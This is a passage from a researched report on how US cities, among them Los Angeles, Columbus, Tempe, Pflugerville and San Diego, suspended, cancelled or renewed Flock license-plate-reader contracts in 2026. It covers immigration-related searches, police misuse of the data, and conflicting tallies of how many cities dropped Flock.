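Flock owned the dozens of cameras, and the Los Angeles police had only a right to use the system. When the contract lapsed, the police lost access, but the cameras may have kept recording. On July 14 the city's Police Commission approved suspending the cameras until there had been more oversight and public input, according to *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026).

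At a press conference that day, Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition warned that Flock could become "a road map for mass deportation". The department responded that it had not used the cameras to help federal immigration efforts, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract* (2026). That may well be true, but it covers only the department's own searches, and in Mountain View outside agencies had made the unapproved searches.

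The Los Angeles police never ruled out going back to Flock. They were still negotiating a new contract on July 23, according to *Want to weigh in on LAPD's use of license plate readers?* (Barajas, 2026). Flock's August terms, which treat customer data as confidential and restore the promise not to sell it, address the kind of objection the department had raised. The changes therefore had a decent chance of winning Los Angeles back, though it isn't clear that they did.

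### Columbus, Cleveland and Dayton

In Columbus, Ohio, immigration searches prompted the first restrictions. In July the police released an audit that found more than 15,000 possible immigration-related searches, and Mayor Andrew Ginther ordered the police to end statewide access to the city's cameras, according to *Ginther orders Columbus police to stop statewide sharing of Flock cameras* (Geniusz, 2026).

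The Columbus figure is more than ten times Denver's count for 2024 and 2025. Columbus may have had a much bigger problem, or its auditors may have used a broader definition. Some of the "possible" immigration searches may have had another purpose, since a Missouri search labeled "immigration" turned out to concern trafficking. But even if many were excluded, a lot would remain.

Ending statewide access was a sensible first step, and it required nothing new from Flock. But on September 3, three weeks after the company's August announcement, Ginther paused police use of the cameras altogether. The next day, police began covering all 65 cameras with plastic bags (Shillcock, 2026, *Columbus begins covering up the city's 65 Flock cameras*). The bags are a crude privacy control, but anyone on the sidewalk can see whether a camera is covered, whereas Mountain View's police took 17 months to notice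 that statewide lookup was on.

Cleveland's council, by contrast, "warily" approved a renewal in July (Oprea, 2026, *Cleveland City Council Warily Approves Flock Safety Renewal*). Cleveland's logs also contained immigration searches, some from after the city had turned on its filter. The August measures can't have persuaded the council, because Flock had not yet announced them.

The split between the two cities was typical of Ohio. Many communities in the state faced resistance to the cameras that summer, and some added safeguards while others ended their contracts, according to *Ohio cities take different approaches to Flock camera privacy concerns* (Richmond and Halloran, 2026).

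Dayton was still investigating misuse of its Flock cameras, and by November 12 it had hired an outside law firm to establish "who knew what and when", according to WHIO's *Dayton hires outside law firm to investigate Flock camera misuse* (2026). Flock's audit tool can show an administrator a strange pattern of searches, but the city can't use it to find out whether the administrator already knew about the pattern.

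### Tempe leaves without finding misuse

Tempe, Arizona, which had used Flock since 2022, stopped sharing its plate data on August 11, 2026, and said it would look for another vendor. Flock announced its new safeguards two days later. Tempe still turned off its 33 cameras on August 26 and dropped the search for a replacement, according to The State Press' *Flock cameras to remain on ASU campus* (2026).

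The city's monthly audits had found no misuse. Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped police close cases, but reports from other Arizona agencies and around the country had convinced the city that the risk of misuse was "frankly too great". One of those agencies was probably in neighboring Chandler. That city had ended its use of Flock earlier that month over misuse of its data, according to De Young (2026), in *Misuse of Chandler Flock data leads to termination of traffic cameras*.

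Flock replied that Tempe could have kept using the system to solve serious crimes "while still respecting privacy". That is reasonable for immigration searches, at least, because once Tempe had stopped sharing its data, officers elsewhere could no longer search its cameras for ICE. Turning the cameras off removed the remaining risks, such as misuse by Tempe's own officers or a court order for the stored data.

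The August measures offered little to a city like Tempe. Flock was about to require an audit tool, but Tempe already audited its searches every month and had found no problems. The city worried about searches that an audit would miss or catch too late.

Council member Bobby Nichols instead compared Flock with red-light and speed cameras, which he said have a "traceable, statistical benefit" in preventing deadly crashes. He said the city had not seen the same from Flock. It is fair to ask Flock for this kind of evidence, because its supporters usually count the cases in which the cameras "helped".

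After Tempe canceled its contract, residents packed a September 24 council meeting on a proposal to ban plate readers, which set council members against the police chief (Adams, 2026, *Tempe councilmembers, police chief at odds over proposed ALPR ban*). By mid-October Tempe had become the first city in Arizona with such a ban (De Young, 2026, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*). Unlike the cancellation, the ban also prevents the police from returning the next year with a contract from another company.

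The council had public support by at least one measure. The State Press cited a survey of 1,627 registered Arizona voters in which nearly 63% opposed plate readers and 82% were concerned about misuse.

### Pflugerville's 1.6 million searches

Pflugerville, Texas, canceled its Flock contract over outside searches. A records request by a resident, Sam Aly, showed that hundreds of outside agencies had searched the city's data about 1.6 million times. Before the council voted, City Manager James Hartshorn ordered staff to cover the camera lenses and shut the system down. On August 25, the council voted unanimously to end the contract, according to Petrovich (2026) in *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*.

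As in Mountain View, most of the officers were probably looking for cars elsewhere, in searches that happened to include Pflugerville's cameras, although Petrovich writes that the agencies had been "quietly mining" the data. Still, the number shows how many people could find out where a Pflugerville resident had driven. The city seems to have learned the number from a resident rather than from Flock or its own police.

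Pflugerville could have kept the cameras and stopped participating in the lookups, as Flagstaff did before it canceled. Twelve days before the vote, Flock also announced an offense filter for cities that want to limit outside searches without ending them, but the council evidently didn't want to try it.

### San Diego changes its mind

San Diego had kept its 500 cameras in December 2025, against the advice of its Privacy Advisory Board. In a November memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025), the board told the council to stop using plate readers until the police revised their annual report on the technology. It also wrote that Flock and the police were violating the city's surveillance ordinance. The police agreed to accept or consider most of the board's dozens of recommendations, Axios reported, and the council kept paying about $2 million a year for the system.

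The same ordinance requires the council to review its surveillance technology every year, so opponents got another chance, and this time they won. In October 2026 council member Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support, and the council's budget committee voted to end the contract. Then it came out that the police department had used plate readers to track one of its officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. Two more members, Raul Campillo and Marni von Wilpert, switched sides, which gave opponents enough votes to override a veto by Mayor Todd Gloria, who said he wouldn't issue one.

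On November 16 the San Diego City Council voted unanimously to end its contract with Flock, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). It also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the city's "smart streetlights", which had 500 cameras, according to KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026). The council kept dozens of other police surveillance technologies.

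Internal Affairs ran the searches reported by NBC 7 San Diego as part of an investigation of an officer. The department said it had used plate readers in six such investigations, each into a specific allegation, and that its policy allowed this. The article's opening makes the incident sound like the stalking cases elsewhere, because it says the officer "may have misused cameras" to track a victim.

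Flock's August measures would probably not have flagged any of these searches, because an Internal Affairs investigation would normally have a case number. The department had also approved them, so an administrator who got an alert would have had no reason to act on it. Campillo still said the searches called "the entire program into question".

Searches run on ICE's behalf cause the same kind of dispute, in which a police department approves of a search and its city doesn't. Software can enforce a rule about what the cameras are for, but San Diego's police and council didn't agree on what the rule should be.

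Campillo asked for an immediate suspension and an audit, and said he would withhold his support until someone showed that the safeguards were adequate. The police had expanded their auditing and tightened their sharing rules a year earlier. Officer misconduct and the department's response to it seem to have mattered more than ICE to the members who switched, although months of pressure from residents had weakened support before the incident became public.

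### Cities that renewed

Oklahoma City's council renewed its contract in mid-August, less than a week after Flock's announcement and despite widespread opposition from residents. It also imposed oversight requirements on the company for the first time, according to Smothers (2026), in *City Council votes to renew contract for controversial Flock cameras*. This suggests the council didn't think Flock's new safeguards were enough. Contract terms also have an advantage over Flock's product rules, which the company can change at any time without a city's agreement.

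In a nonbinding vote in early September, all but three Dallas council members rejected a budget amendment that would have ended funding for Flock, according to *Majority of Dallas City Council indicates support for keeping Flock cameras* (Cardona, 2026).

Dallas's use of Flock affects other cities because its officers can search the data those cities share. In March 2025, a Dallas account ran the "ICE+ERO" search across 6,674 networks. If Dallas had given up Flock, its officers would have lost their accounts along with the cameras, and cities that share data with Dallas would have had one less department to worry about. Those cities had no vote in the decision, but they can block Dallas in their own settings or use the offense filter, which depends on Dallas officers labeling their searches honestly.

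Carrollton, a Texas city near Dallas (not the Georgia town whose police help federal agents "no questions asked"), renewed its Flock contract on September 15. Residents had raised concerns about surveillance, transparency and cost. Rivas Valenzuela (2026) gives the case for the cameras in its headline, *'It's the best tool we have.' Carrollton renews Flock camera contract*. The new contract covers 82 cameras for three years, according to WBAP's *Carrollton Council Renews Flock Camera Contract Despite Privacy Concerns* (2026).

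Carrollton's three-year agreement is a long commitment to a product whose rules changed several times in the previous 18 months. San Diego's yearly review let its council reconsider when the facts changed. Carrollton's council may find that harder, depending on the agreement's terms for leaving early.

None of these renewals seems to have resulted from the August measures. Cleveland decided before them, Oklahoma City wanted more than they offered, and in Dallas and Carrollton support for the cameras as a police tool seems to have been strong enough without the measures.

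### How many cities left

In 2026, several organizations counted departures from Flock, and the highest total was about seven times the lowest. NPR found at least 30 localities in February. In July, the ACLU counted more than 55 in the past year, according to Curl's *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (2026). DeFlock, a project that maps plate readers, counted more than 50 between January and August. At the end of August, Secure Justice, the Oakland group that had challenged San Francisco's account of its searches, had counted 214, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

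| Who counted | Published | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | February 2026 | At least 30 | Up to February 2026 |
| ACLU | July 2026 | More than 55 | The past year |
| DeFlock | August 2026 | More than 50 | Since January 2026 |
| Secure Justice | End of August 2026 | 214 | Since 2021 |

Much of the gap arises because the counts cover different periods. Secure Justice's list goes back to 2021, and 49 of its 214 entries are from before 2026. Another 90 are from August 2026, after the ACLU had published its figure. That leaves about 75 for January through July, which is not far from DeFlock's total.

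Different definitions probably explain the rest of the gap. TechSpot writes that 214 cities and counties "have dropped Flock", but Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and pauses, as well as sheriffs and other institutions, so Los Angeles qualifies even though its police were trying to negotiate a new deal. Volunteers maintain the list and date each entry by the vote, the announcement or the news report rather than by when the cameras were turned off. The ACLU's figure may also be narrower because Curl's article attributes those departures to concern about immigration officials' access to data, while Secure Justice counts cities that left for any reason, including cost.

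Secure Justice's figure is the best measure of the size of the backlash, although it is the least useful for estimating how many cities left because of ICE. It is also out of date because it predates the decisions Albany, Columbia and San Diego made that fall.

August had about four times as many entries as July. The Washington Post's report on officers who had stalked people came out early that month, and Flock announced its safeguards a week later. The monthly total can't show whether departures slowed after the announcement, but Tempe and Pflugerville both left in the two weeks that followed.

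Even 214 is a small share of Flock's business. It would be about 4% of the more than 5,000 communities that Flock says use its products, according to TechSpot. Flock has also put its number of police customers at 5,000 to 7,000. In principle, cancellations could weaken the network by leaving police with fewer places to search, as Brian Hofer of Secure Justice argued, and this applies to searches for ICE too. But San Diego's 500 cameras are less than half a percent of the roughly 120,000 that Flock operates, so an officer searching nationwide would hardly notice the loss so far.

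Flock's spokesperson, Courtney Terlecki, said that new city partnerships had outnumbered "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026. The company didn't say how many customers it had added, so outsiders can't check the ratio. If Flock had counted all 165 of Secure Justice's entries for the year, it would have added about 1,650 cities in eight months, or about a third of its stated total, which seems like too many. More likely, Flock counted far fewer departures, perhaps by leaving out suspensions and contracts that cities ended early, which aren't strictly nonrenewals.

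The ratio is also weak evidence about the months after August. Flock's job cuts in December make it harder to believe that customer departures were a minor problem, although growing companies sometimes lay people off too.

### What happened after a city left

In Minnesota, Flock cameras stayed active after cities including Plymouth and Dayton (not the Dayton in Ohio) had canceled their contracts, according to Charles (2026), in *City Votes to Cancel Flock Surveillance Cameras. The Company Just Ignores Them*. The headline, from a conservative opinion site, is probably too harsh, since the article's summary describes disputes over removal. As long as a camera records, someone may be able to search its data, so a city that cancels should turn off all sharing the same day and, if it can, cover the lenses.

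Cameras owned by other organizations also stay in use when a city turns off its own. Arizona State University owns 20 Flock cameras on its Tempe campus and kept using them after the city's were turned off. University police said they use the data only in investigations. Flock's system can therefore still record drivers in Tempe, and the university, not the city council, controls the sharing settings for those cameras.

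Some cities wanted to keep plate readers but switch companies. Santa Cruz had left that option open in January. In Columbia, Missouri, dozens of residents urged the council to leave Flock, and on November 9 it voted 5–2 not to renew its contract (Matos, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*, 2026). About a week later, the council approved a motion to look for alternatives to the cameras (KBIA, *City Council approves motion to identify alternatives to Flock cameras*, 2026).

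Albany, California's contract with Flock was due to end on September 11. The city council considered replacing it with a Motorola Solutions contract for fewer cameras, but rejected that contract on September 8 amid concerns about privacy and surveillance, particularly around immigration, according to Aleksey (2026) in *Flock is out*.

Albany's council had good reason not to assume that switching vendors would solve the problem. Illinois auditors had found in 2025 that police in Forest Park were sharing data from a Motorola system with CBP. Terlecki later claimed that Flock's major competitors all have DHS contracts, but that doesn't establish that Motorola has one. Flock's denials in 2025 covered only DHS contracts, so a council that leaves Flock over ICE should get a written answer from the next vendor about contracts with DHS, trial accounts, and searches that local police run for federal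 agents.
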